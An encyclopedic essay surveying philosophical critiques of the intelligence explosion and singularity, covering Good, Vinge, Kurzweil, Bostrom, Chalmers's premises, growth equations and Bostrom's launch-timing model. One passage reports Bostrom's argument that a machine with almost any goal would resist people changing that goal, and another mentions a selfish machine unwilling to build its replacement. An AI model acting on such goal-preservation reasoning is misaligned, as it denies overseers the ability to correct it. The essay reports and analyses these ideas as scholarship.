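# Philosophy of Technology Critiques of the Intelligence Explosion and the Singularity

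## The singularity idea and the main theories of technology

A technological singularity is a predicted point after which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for humans to foresee, usually because of machine intelligence. The best-known route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because each improved machine helps to build a better one. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed both ideas in the second half of the twentieth century, and philosophers have argued over them since.

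Some critics of the singularity idea come from the philosophy of technology, which studies what technology is, how it relates to human values and what way of life comes with it. They object to the view of technology behind the forecast. They argue that singularity writers first decide what is good, or what the world ultimately consists of, and only then bring in technology, as a means or as an abstract force. According to these critics, singularity writers say almost nothing about actual machines or the people who design, repair and work with them.

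### From Good to Bostrom

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in his account of the conversation. I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, introduced them in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Such a machine could therefore design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good was hopeful about it, and his article opens with the claim that the survival of man depends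 on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the event its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He described several ways it might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might bind people and computers very closely, or biologists might improve the brain. He was also much less comfortable than Good about whether people could control superhuman intelligence.

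The inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the idea into a theory of history. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He based this on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that evolution inherently speeds up and that technology continues biological evolution. In his models, the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of its first years. He expected humans to eventually merge with their technology, whereas Good had expected them to be left far behind.

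The philosopher Nick Bostrom then narrowed the subject again. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) had defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) kept the term "intelligence explosion" but dropped "singularity", because he thought writers had used it in too many senses and it had picked up a techno-utopian air. He also declined to rest his case on curves of past economic growth, so objections to Kurzweil's graphs do not refute Bostrom's argument.

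In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Eden (2016) found that all the careful accounts of the singularity share three features: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity in human history. They differ over who becomes superintelligent. Accounts in which software does tend to focus on danger, while those in which people do, enhanced by technology, are usually utopian. Eden blames much of the misunderstanding in the debate on readers who confuse the two scenarios.

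### Four views of technology, with a car

Philosophers of technology disagree about how machines relate to human purposes. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, Feenberg (2003) sorted the main positions by two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral or carries values. The second is whether people decide how technology develops or inventors merely follow its own laws of development.

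Instrumentalists hold that technology is neutral and under human control. On this view, a car is equally suited to taking a surgeon to the hospital and a robber away from the bank, and the driver chooses the purpose and is responsible for it. Feenberg calls this the standard modern view, which most people hold without reflection, and connects it with the liberal faith in progress. It also limits what one can ask about technology because, as Swer (2014) points out in *Determining technology*, instrumentalists treat ethical and political questions as questions about how a technology is used, not about the technology itself.

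Technological determinists think that technological development is the main cause of social change. As cars become common, for example, towns spread out and shops move to the ring road, until even people who never wanted a car need one to get to work. In Feenberg's scheme, determinists agree with instrumentalists that technology is neutral, because it serves needs that all humans share. The car extends the feet, much as the computer extends the brain. But determinists think people are not free to refuse it. Swer distinguishes a strict version of determinism, in which the present state of technology and the laws of nature together allow only one future for society, from a loose version, in which technology shapes and limits what a society can become. Swer argues that hardly anyone has defended the strict version, so refuting it achieves little.

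Feenberg tests these two views against the history of Japan. In the nineteenth century, the Meiji government took an instrumentalist approach, importing Western technology to serve traditional Eastern goals. The technology soon appeared to undermine those goals. This seems to support determinism, but Feenberg grants that scholars still dispute how much of its originality Japan has kept.

Substantivists go further and say that technology has built-in values as well as its own direction. Feenberg explains the difference by asking whether technology is more like money or more like a religion. Money, at least at first sight, fits into any way of life, while a religion commits its followers to one and excludes others. For a substantivist, the car is like a religion because driving rearranges a town's life around speed as well as shortening journeys, and the street stops being a place where children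 play.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, author of *The Technological Society*, gave the most influential account of this kind. He used "technique" to mean the whole body of rational methods, not just machinery, that people use to seek the most efficient result, in offices and armies as well as factories. These methods depend on one another, so changing one disturbs many others. For example, a faster car needs better roads, which attract traffic, which in turn requires signals, licences, insurance and emergency medicine. Each of these has its own specialists, whose search for more efficient methods creates work for others. Technique is self-augmenting in the sense that it grows this way without anyone directing the whole. Ellul thought that traditions, feelings and individual judgement gave way to it wherever they reduced efficiency.

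The growing system Ellul describes clearly resembles a machine that improves itself, but it is a social system that includes human beings, and no part of it has to be intelligent. Not everyone classes Ellul as a substantivist. Swer considers him a particular sort of determinist, who worries that people apply technical reasoning outside its proper field. This is a milder criticism than saying that technique is a rival creed.

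The central claim of the fourth view, technological mediation, is that artefacts shape what people perceive, do and value while using them. The American philosopher Don Ihde, whose early work Swer follows, described three relations between people and machines, all of which occur in driving. In the "embodiment" relation, a driver at ease behind the wheel feels the road through the car and hardly notices the car itself. In the "hermeneutic" relation, she attends to the machine and reads it, as when she checks the fuel gauge. In the "background" relation, the traffic lights, pumps and road network operate around her with almost no attention from her.

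The embodiment relation seems to favour instrumentalism, since the driver barely notices the car as something separate from their own intention. But Ihde denied that this relation is neutral, because every such extension amplifies some part of experience and reduces another. A driver covers far more country than a walker but hears and smells much less of it. These effects do not require technology to have a will of its own. Swer suggests that instrumentalists overlook the machine because it works so smoothly, while determinists notice it as a separate thing and are then tempted to credit it with intentions. He adds that the two camps often study different objects, with instrumentalists tending to focus on single artefacts and determinists on large systems. Different conclusions could easily be justified for a car and for a national road system.

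Singularity writers lean toward different theories of technology. Vinge is close to determinism when he writes that the Singularity will happen if it can, because the competitive advantage of each advance in automation would defeat any ban. He adds, however, that humans, as the initiators, still have some freedom over the starting conditions. Transhumanists more often sound like instrumentalists.

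### Transhumanism and the two posthumanisms

Transhumanists believe that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through science and technology, according to a definition that More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, takes from the movement's own FAQ. The claim that improvement is desirable matters more than the claim that it is possible. Transhumanists think that longer lives and sharper minds would be good, and that people should be free to pursue them. More, who gave the philosophy its modern form in 1990, insists that no specific prediction is essential to it. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, likewise reports that some transhumanists find the singularity likely while others expect no sudden change from AI. A critic could therefore refute the forecast of a singularity without refuting transhumanism, and someone else could accept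 the forecast but dread the outcome.

"Posthumanism" covers two further positions that have little in common. John Danaher distinguishes them in a 2015 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), drawing on the philosopher David Roden. Critical posthumanists, who work mostly in the humanities, reject the idea of a unified, rational, self-governing subject that stands apart from the world and merely uses tools. In their view, the boundaries between mind, body and surroundings are fluid, and modern technology makes them more so. They accuse transhumanists of keeping the old humanist ideal and simply wanting more of it. They see plans to upload a mind to a computer as a good example, because such plans seem to require a self that can be separated from its body.

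More answers part of this criticism. He says that most transhumanists are functionalists, who think that a mental state consists in what it does, so it always needs a physical medium but not necessarily a biological one. They also widely accept that the self is neither simple nor indivisible. This rebuts the charge that uploading requires an immaterial soul. It is less effective against the other half of the complaint, because a functionalist can still describe technology as something that a person picks up and applies to herself.

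Roden's own position is speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of humans could cease to be human through technical alteration. Someone can hold this view without welcoming the prospect. Roden also uses "posthuman" differently from More, who uses it for people who have gained what many already want: freedom from disease and ageing, greater abilities and more refined emotions. Danaher illustrates Roden's idea with a hive mind, in which much of what humans now value might have no place.

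### Two forms of the objection

Philosophers object to singularity thinking in two ways. One objection is that it fixes values first and then treats technology as a means of serving them. A clear example is More's recommendation to design technologies "not as ends in themselves but as effective means for improving life", which requires knowing what counts as an improvement before choosing the means. A theorist of mediation will reply that technologies change the values they are meant to serve. Motorists, for example, came to have views about distance, punctuality and independence that their grandparents could not have consulted when deciding whether to build roads, and a technology that alters thinking itself should unsettle values more than the car did. The objection has some force, but More's principles include continual ethical self-improvement, so he does not assume that values stay fixed.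 His critics have to show that using technology changes values in ways that deliberate reflection cannot anticipate or govern.

In the other form, an ontology (a theory of what exists and what kinds of thing there are) is fixed in advance, and technology only expresses it. Kurzweil is the natural target. He writes that the evolution of patterns "constitutes the ultimate story of our world", and divides that story into six epochs, from physics and chemistry through DNA, brains and technology to the merger of technology with human intelligence and finally a universe saturated with intelligence. In this scheme, a car and a computer are two moments in the growth of order, and it hardly matters to the overall direction why one design failed or who keeps another running.

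Neither complaint applies to every writer on the singularity. Vinge expressly denied that a superhuman machine would be humankind's "tool", so the complaint about treating technology as a mere means largely doesn't apply to him. Bostrom declines to rely on growth curves, which makes him less open to the complaint about cosmic evolution, though critics can still look for hidden assumptions in his idea of intelligence.

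Critics also support their objections in different ways, and each kind of support can refute only certain claims. A close reading may show that Kurzweil's prose depends on a metaphysical story, but he could drop the story and keep the forecast. A growth model can show whether machine improvement speeds up or dies away under stated assumptions, and may reveal that the result depends entirely on a premise everyone took for granted. It cannot settle whether the outcome is desirable. Experiments on current AI systems can overturn claims about what those systems do, such as the claim that they carry out research without human help, but have no direct bearing on whether values can come before technology. That question calls for conceptual argument. If such an argument succeeds, it holds however capable the machines become, and for the same reason it cannot establish whether or when an intelligence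 explosion will occur.

Neglecting these differences has harmed the debate. Eden reports that by 2009 his group could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking, and that later critics often attacked the plots of films about robot uprisings. He gives more credit to the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier rises in complexity on a cosmic scale. Even if Chaisson is right, superintelligent machines may still arrive, and his objection does not affect Good's reasoning about machines that design machines.

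## The arguments for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Vinge's argument would work for almost any technology. Roden points out in *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) that any of the routes Vinge listed would do, as would some process nobody has yet thought of. Roden adds one condition, that the technology be "extendible", so that improving it yields a corresponding increase in the intelligence it produces. A defender can count the argument's generality as a strength because the argument survives the failure of any one design, but a philosopher of technology will be suspicious of it for the same reason. Whether a technology is extendible depends on how it works, so assessing the argument still requires looking at actual machines.

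The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's short passage into a formal argument. His version and those of Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil rest on nine premises between them:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people in all such activities will also surpass them in designing machines.
2. People will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
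3. They will build it by a method that they can easily improve, and improving the method will soon yield a machine more intelligent than any human.
4. Each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.
5. Other abilities that matter, such as scientific or military ability, rise with the ability that improves itself.
6. Nothing prevents people or machines from using their ability to build better machines.
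7. The effort that goes into improving a machine grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.
8. Technological progress as a whole has accelerated for a very long time and will continue to do so.
9. Beyond a certain point, the results will be too strange for humans to foresee.

Premises 1 to 6 make up the argument that Good sketched and Chalmers completed. Bostrom's equation depends on premise 7, Kurzweil's forecast on premise 8, and Vinge's idea of a singularity on premise 9.

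### Good on designing machines

Six years before his well-known 1965 article, Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. This version requires only that the machine be good at design. In the 1965 version, the machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, so it is by definition a better designer. Chalmers spells out the next step. A machine that designs better than people do can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself.

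Premise 1 treats design as something that happens entirely in thought. Engineers also build prototypes, wait for parts, run tests and learn from what breaks, and a more intelligent designer does not necessarily get faster results from a furnace or a chip factory. Evidence that most design time goes into thinking would therefore support the premise, but a superhuman thinker would gain much less if most of that time goes into trials.

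Good was more specific about machinery than the argument required. In the abstract of his 1965 article, he predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, and he explained part of its behaviour with a theory of how groups of neurons work together. He declined to describe only the later machines, which other machines would design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The complaint that singularity writers ignore actual machines therefore applies more fairly to the second half of his argument than to the first.

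### Chalmers on the steps to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for AI to arrive, decades more for AI+, and decades after that for AI++.

Chalmers offers two arguments for premise 2, that people will build AI. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no ordinary computer can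 do what a brain does. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build another kind of artificial system on whatever principles the brain uses. John Searle objected that a perfect imitation of a mind might understand nothing. Chalmers responds by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing. The premise's only assumption about technology is that engineers can reproduce by some means what nature has produced. A working machine would prove the premise, but failed attempts only gradually make it less plausible. Chalmers concedes that AI researchers had a long record of misplaced optimism when he wrote.

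The kind of technology matters much more to premise 3. Chalmers's example of a method that people cannot extend is biological reproduction, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point, making a simulation of an average brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. So the first argument for premise 2 does not directly support premise 3. Chalmers thinks simulated brains would at least help researchers find a better method. He also thinks conventional programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are all likely to be extendible, because programmers have been able to improve almost every program yet written. That is a generalization from engineering experience, and further experience could overturn it. For example, a learning method might improve for years and then stop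 improving with more data or larger computers.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Good's reasoning shows at best that each machine can design a better one, not that the improvements stay large. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, the second 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5 percent more intelligent than the second, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the people who built the first. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this kind may be the most serious obstacle within the argument. He responds that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale of possible minds, but it separates someone who designs a computer from someone who designs nothing of importance. The example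 is weaker than it looks, because the computer also depended on other people's mathematics and engineering, and because Turing and the average person had very different training.

There is also a problem of measurement. If intelligence doubles with each generation on one scale, it rises by the same fixed amount each time on a logarithmic scale, so whether it "explodes" depends on the scale. Chalmers admits this and limits the argument to scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also shows how to do without intelligence altogether. Let G(x) be the amount of some ability, such as programming, that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest amount of it that x can build into another system. The ability is self-amplifying if two conditions hold:

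- G′(x) is greater than G(x) for the people who start the process.
- Whenever one system in the series has more of the ability than another, the ratio between their values of G′ is at least as large as the ratio between their values of G.

If people can build a machine 1.1 times as good at programming as they are, and each machine can build one at least 1.1 times as good as itself, then programming ability grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. Framing the argument around programming makes it clearer, since researchers can test programming more easily than general intelligence. They would still need a scale on which "1.1 times as good" means something. The second condition is the proportionality thesis again, stated precisely enough for someone to look for a counterexample.

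Chalmers needs premise 5 because an explosion in programming ability alone might interest few people besides programmers. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with a self-amplifying ability than that happiness would. He adds that the link can be indirect, because a superb designer of machines need not be happy to design happy ones. Human test scores give little guidance here because abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines, so the relevant evidence has to come from machines.

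Premise 6 covers "defeaters", Chalmers's term for anything that might stop a system from using an ability it has. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Others are motives, since people may forbid the research or the machines may not care to continue it. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. But when he raised the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such machines, since a foreign power might then build them first.

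Chalmers acknowledges that a shortage of resources could be classified as either a lack of ability or a defeater, and philosophers of technology have reason to examine that choice closely. If a machine could design a better successor but has no chips to run it on, one may say that it has the ability but circumstances defeat it, or that it lacks the ability. If the shortage is a defeater, the conclusion "absent defeaters, there will be AI++" holds even in a world with no spare chips, and the argument leaves out the mines, factories and workers that produce them. If the shortage is a lack of ability, premise 4 becomes a claim about an entire industry and is much harder to support. An advocate can accept that harder task. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, describes a loop in which robots mine materials, build chip factories and run them, and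 the resulting chips are used to train AI systems that design better robots. Forethought also points out that every such loop has time lags, which make an extremely sudden transition unlikely.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a compact version in 1996. In his version, computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and machines equal to human researchers take over that work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series of doublings is complete in four years. Yudkowsky later gave up the estimate and the reasoning from hardware trends behind it. In this calculation, only thinking time delays a better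 chip. If a factory needs three months to make each new chip, however fast the designers think, every doubling takes at least three months, and the infinite series can't be completed in a finite time.

A faster mind is also not necessarily a better one. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought "strong superhumanity" would need a different kind of mind, and complained that most speculation about superintelligence is limited to the weak kind.

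Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world, running on ever faster computers while ordinary humans watch from outside. If the minds and their simulated surroundings speed up together, the participants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down and finally stop. For a while, the human observers can record events and replay them in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later they can measure only coarse statistical properties. Efficiently compressed information looks like random noise, so in the end they may have no way to tell that anything intelligent is going on. Hutter concludes that speed may explode without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing an explosion of intelligence.

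Hutter's result depends on the surroundings speeding up too. If only the thinker speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation but gets fewer observations per thought, and Hutter suspects that reflection can extract only so much from limited information. A machine that has to learn from physical experiments would be in this position. The society could also use extra computing power to add members instead of improving individual minds. Each mind would then stay as it was, and Hutter sees no clear link between the number of minds involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

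Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, for example, no player can do better than the perfect strategy, however fast they think. He and Shane Legg have defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, scored from zero to one, with a theoretical agent called AIXI at the top. No computer can run AIXI, though a series of machines could keep getting closer to it. Intelligence cannot explode on this scale because scores cannot exceed one. Replacing the score I with 1/(1 − I) gives a number that rises to infinity as I approaches one, even though the machines are the same. Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum but cannot rule it out, and he thinks a tiny advantage on the scale might still decide which agent wins a competition. His scale therefore allows premise 4 to fail but does not guarantee that it does.

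### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's account concerns how quickly the change would happen. The online reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his distinctions: a slow takeoff from human-level machines to superintelligence lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed depends on a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

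Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. His orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, concerns how dangerous the result would be and is not part of the equation.

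Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Let the system's intelligence be I, and let the effort be aI + b, where aI comes from the system and b from outside. If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (aI + b) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises with intelligence, as cI + d, then

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

and as I becomes large the rate settles at a/c. Intelligence then grows in a straight line, and there is no explosion. Benthall thinks this plausible because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If recalcitrance falls instead, growth outruns even an exponential curve: in one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18. The equation allows all three outcomes, so the forecast comes entirely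 from premise 7.

That premise is hard to test as it stands. Benthall notes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. In a forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, a reader describes checking every index entry for the term in Bostrom's book and finding it explained only through the other two quantities. Without an independent measure, the equation fits any history, because slow progress can always be attributed to high recalcitrance. To support or refute premise 7, someone would have to measure effort separately, in researchers' hours, money or computing power, and compare it with the improvement it produced.

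Benthall tries to make recalcitrance concrete by examining one task, prediction. A system that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can improve only until it applies those rules perfectly and runs as fast as its hardware allows. It cannot intelligently revise its starting assumptions without data, which it has to get by interacting with the world. He concludes that a system cannot get far by rewriting itself in isolation and that critics should worry more about who controls data. However, the argument does not establish how far below these limits a given system starts, so there may be room for enormous improvement before they matter. The argument is more effective against the claim that a program could become superintelligent in isolation than against the claim that one could do so by buying hardware and collecting data.

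Bostrom argues for low recalcitrance partly on the grounds that a new human-level machine could quickly read the internet or move to more hardware. Several participants in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why its developers would not have already used such easy improvements to get it to human level. One participant answered that a machine might be able to use these resources only after crossing a threshold, such as learning to read at all. The answer depends on how developers actually reach each level of performance, which the equation does not describe.

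### Kurzweil's trend

Kurzweil's argument has a different structure. According to his law of accelerating returns, evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner. His six epochs are the largest of these stages.

This resembles Good's feedback loop, but it doesn't require machines to design their successors. Most of the acceleration Kurzweil describes took place before there were computers, and in his fourth epoch, technology, people do the designing. He believes the trend is billions of years old, and self-improving machines are its latest stage. He therefore supports premise 8 with a set of curves. The premise treats technology as one continuous process that goes on after any particular technique is exhausted. When one kind of circuit reaches its limit, for example, he expects another to replace it.

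Historical data provide only limited evidence for or against such a claim. The milestones Kurzweil plots cluster near the present, as they would on any list whose compiler knew more about recent centuries than remote ones. Hutter calls him a master of producing such plots and repeats the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's warning about the selection of data. Critics add that growth in nature usually follows an S-curve. A population in a new habitat multiplies, then levels off as food runs short. The early part of that curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential one, so the same data can fit either endless acceleration or an approaching plateau.

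The economist Robin Hanson, whom Hutter cites, also extrapolates from the past, but he looks at sudden jumps in the rate of economic growth. He estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before agriculture, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, so another jump might bring a doubling every month or even every week. He has only two earlier jumps to extrapolate from, which is very few. Neither forecast depends on Good's reasoning, since a proof that machines cannot improve themselves would not change the historical data.

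### Vinge and the word "singularity"

Vinge supports premise 9 with an analogy. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection allows, while humans try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such trials at far higher speeds would differ from people as people differ from other animals. The analogy makes great change plausible, but it does not show that the change is entirely unforeseeable. Vinge also makes some predictions about the later period, such as minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves.

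Vinge was more careful about what would show him wrong. If a single neuron does much more computing than most people believed, he wrote, the hardware of his day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and there would be no runaway. His forecast therefore depended on whether chip design could be automated, although his general argument doesn't specify a technology.

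Chalmers repeats Yudkowsky's division of singularity writers into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon (Vinge) and an intelligence explosion (Good). Critics have questioned whether one word can cover all three, and they pose a trilemma. Taken literally, a singularity is a point where a mathematical function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, and such points occur in theories but probably never in nature. If the word is a metaphor for very rapid progress, the evidence for it is a set of growth curves that are equally consistent with a coming plateau. If it is neither literal nor metaphorical, it is meaningless. These critics recommend dropping the word.

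The literal sense of "singularity" does apply to the calculation in which infinitely many generations of machines fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity, but he answers that machines might still come close enough to the physical limits to leave humans far behind. The critics object that this relies on both the literal and the metaphorical sense of the word. Their complaint about metaphor is effective against Kurzweil, whose case consists of growth curves, but much less so against Good and Chalmers, who argue from what a better designer could do. The critics themselves accept that machines of superhuman intelligence may arrive without any singularity, and rejecting the word does not refute premises 1 to 6.

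## Conceptual arguments that values cannot be settled before the technology

The premises of the intelligence explosion are about what machines could do, not what people should want from them. Singularity writers usually answer that second question separately, before they consider the technology. Critics who think technology changes the values it serves can therefore object even to a superintelligent machine that does exactly what its makers intended.

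### Goals first, machines second

In his 1990 definition of transhumanism, More writes of taking intelligent life beyond its human form "by means of science and technology, guided by life-promoting principles and values". He adds that transhumanism includes many claims about goals but none about specific means or schedules. A transhumanist could therefore switch from gene therapy to brain implants and keep the same goals.

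Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates goals from machines in another way. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This is a claim about which minds are possible and does not predict which ones engineers will build. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can have that skill whatever it is trying to achieve, so a superintelligent machine could have the single final goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The thesis is limited to "almost" any combination because a very simple mind could not hold a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a machine whose goal was to become stupid would not stay superintelligent for long.

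If intelligence does not bring good goals with it, developers have to supply them. Bostrom argues that they may have only one chance, because a machine with almost any goal would do less to achieve that goal if people changed it, and so has a reason to stop them. Developers would therefore have to choose the right goals and install them before the machine became too powerful to correct. Bostrom did not expect anyone to write out a complete list of human values, and he discussed a proposal by Yudkowsky in which the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The machine would still start from the wishes of the people alive when its makers switched it on.

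### Bostrom's calculation of when to launch

Bostrom (2026) quantifies this way of thinking in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he asks when people should launch a superintelligent machine if they consider only the interests of those already alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise eventually die.

The benefit side of the calculation begins with a death rate. In rich countries, about 0.07 percent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone at that rate for life, the average remaining life would be 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,429 years, which Bostrom rounds to 1,400. A few very long lives raise this average, and half of the people would die within about 990 years. Without superintelligence, he puts the average remaining life at 40 years. If x is the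 probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching immediately gives people a longer expected life than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

Bostrom then allows for delay. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The best time to wait is

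t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk today is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. The best wait is then a little over nine years, and the risk at launch is about 19 percent. The launch risk depends only on the two death rates and the speed of safety research. With the same speed of research, people who start at 80 percent should also wait until the risk has fallen to 19 percent, which takes them about 14 years.

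The formula follows from its assumptions, but one of them overstates the harm of delay. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die every year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of a world population of 8.2 billion. The rates differ because most deaths come late in life, so an average of 40 remaining years does not mean that one person in forty dies this year. With the actual rate, the best time to launch by the same reasoning is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes about 20 years, or a few years less if the ageing of people now alive is included.

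These formulas represent the machine as a launch date, a risk that falls over time, and a longer life afterwards. The risk term covers all the difficulty of giving the machine acceptable goals. In his more elaborate models, Bostrom expects safety research to progress only moderately until a capable system exists, because researchers cannot test algorithms that nobody has yet invented. Once they can study the real system, he expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore advises moving quickly to the point where such a machine is possible and then being ready to pause before putting it into general use. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper for favouring acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

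None of the models describes what people would use the machine for, who would run it, or how living with it would change what they want. Bostrom acknowledges some of this outside the mathematics. He notes that the launch may be a gradual process, that nobody can simply set its date, and that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes. In a note at the top of the paper's online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

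Human values enter the model as constants. One version discounts future years by 3 percent annually. Another assumes that each extra year of life matters somewhat less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from research in health economics. With that figure, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, rather than 35 times as much. The research reflects the preferences of people with ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether a person who expected to live for a thousand years would feel the same way about risk.

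Bostrom's formula makes it possible to test how much a change in values would matter. He includes weights for the quality of life before and after the launch, and normally assumes that life afterwards is at least as good. Suppose instead that people come to judge it much worse. The highest acceptable risk then changes as follows:

| Quality of life afterwards | If 1,400 years remain | If 60 years remain |
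|---|---|---|
| Twice as good as now | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| The same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Half as good | 94.3% | No risk acceptable |
| A tenth as good | 71.4% | No risk acceptable |

With 1,400 years at stake, the acceptable risk stays very high even if people drastically change how they judge their lives, so a critic gains little by predicting that values will change somewhat. The change matters much more in the 60-year column, which Bostrom includes in case medicine fails to stop ageing. A more radical critic could say that the weights have no definite value, because people before and after the launch would measure quality by different standards and there is no neutral way to compare them. That critic would need evidence that technology changes the standards.

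### Ultrasound and the new duties of parents

The best-known evidence comes from ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, used them to apply Ihde's theory of mediation to ethics. When he wrote, Dutch clinics offered pregnant women two routine scans. The scan at 10 to 12 weeks dates the pregnancy and shows the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome. The scan at 20 weeks checks the fetus's whole body for defects. Dutch law permits abortion under certain conditions up to the 24th week, so it is still possible after the second scan.

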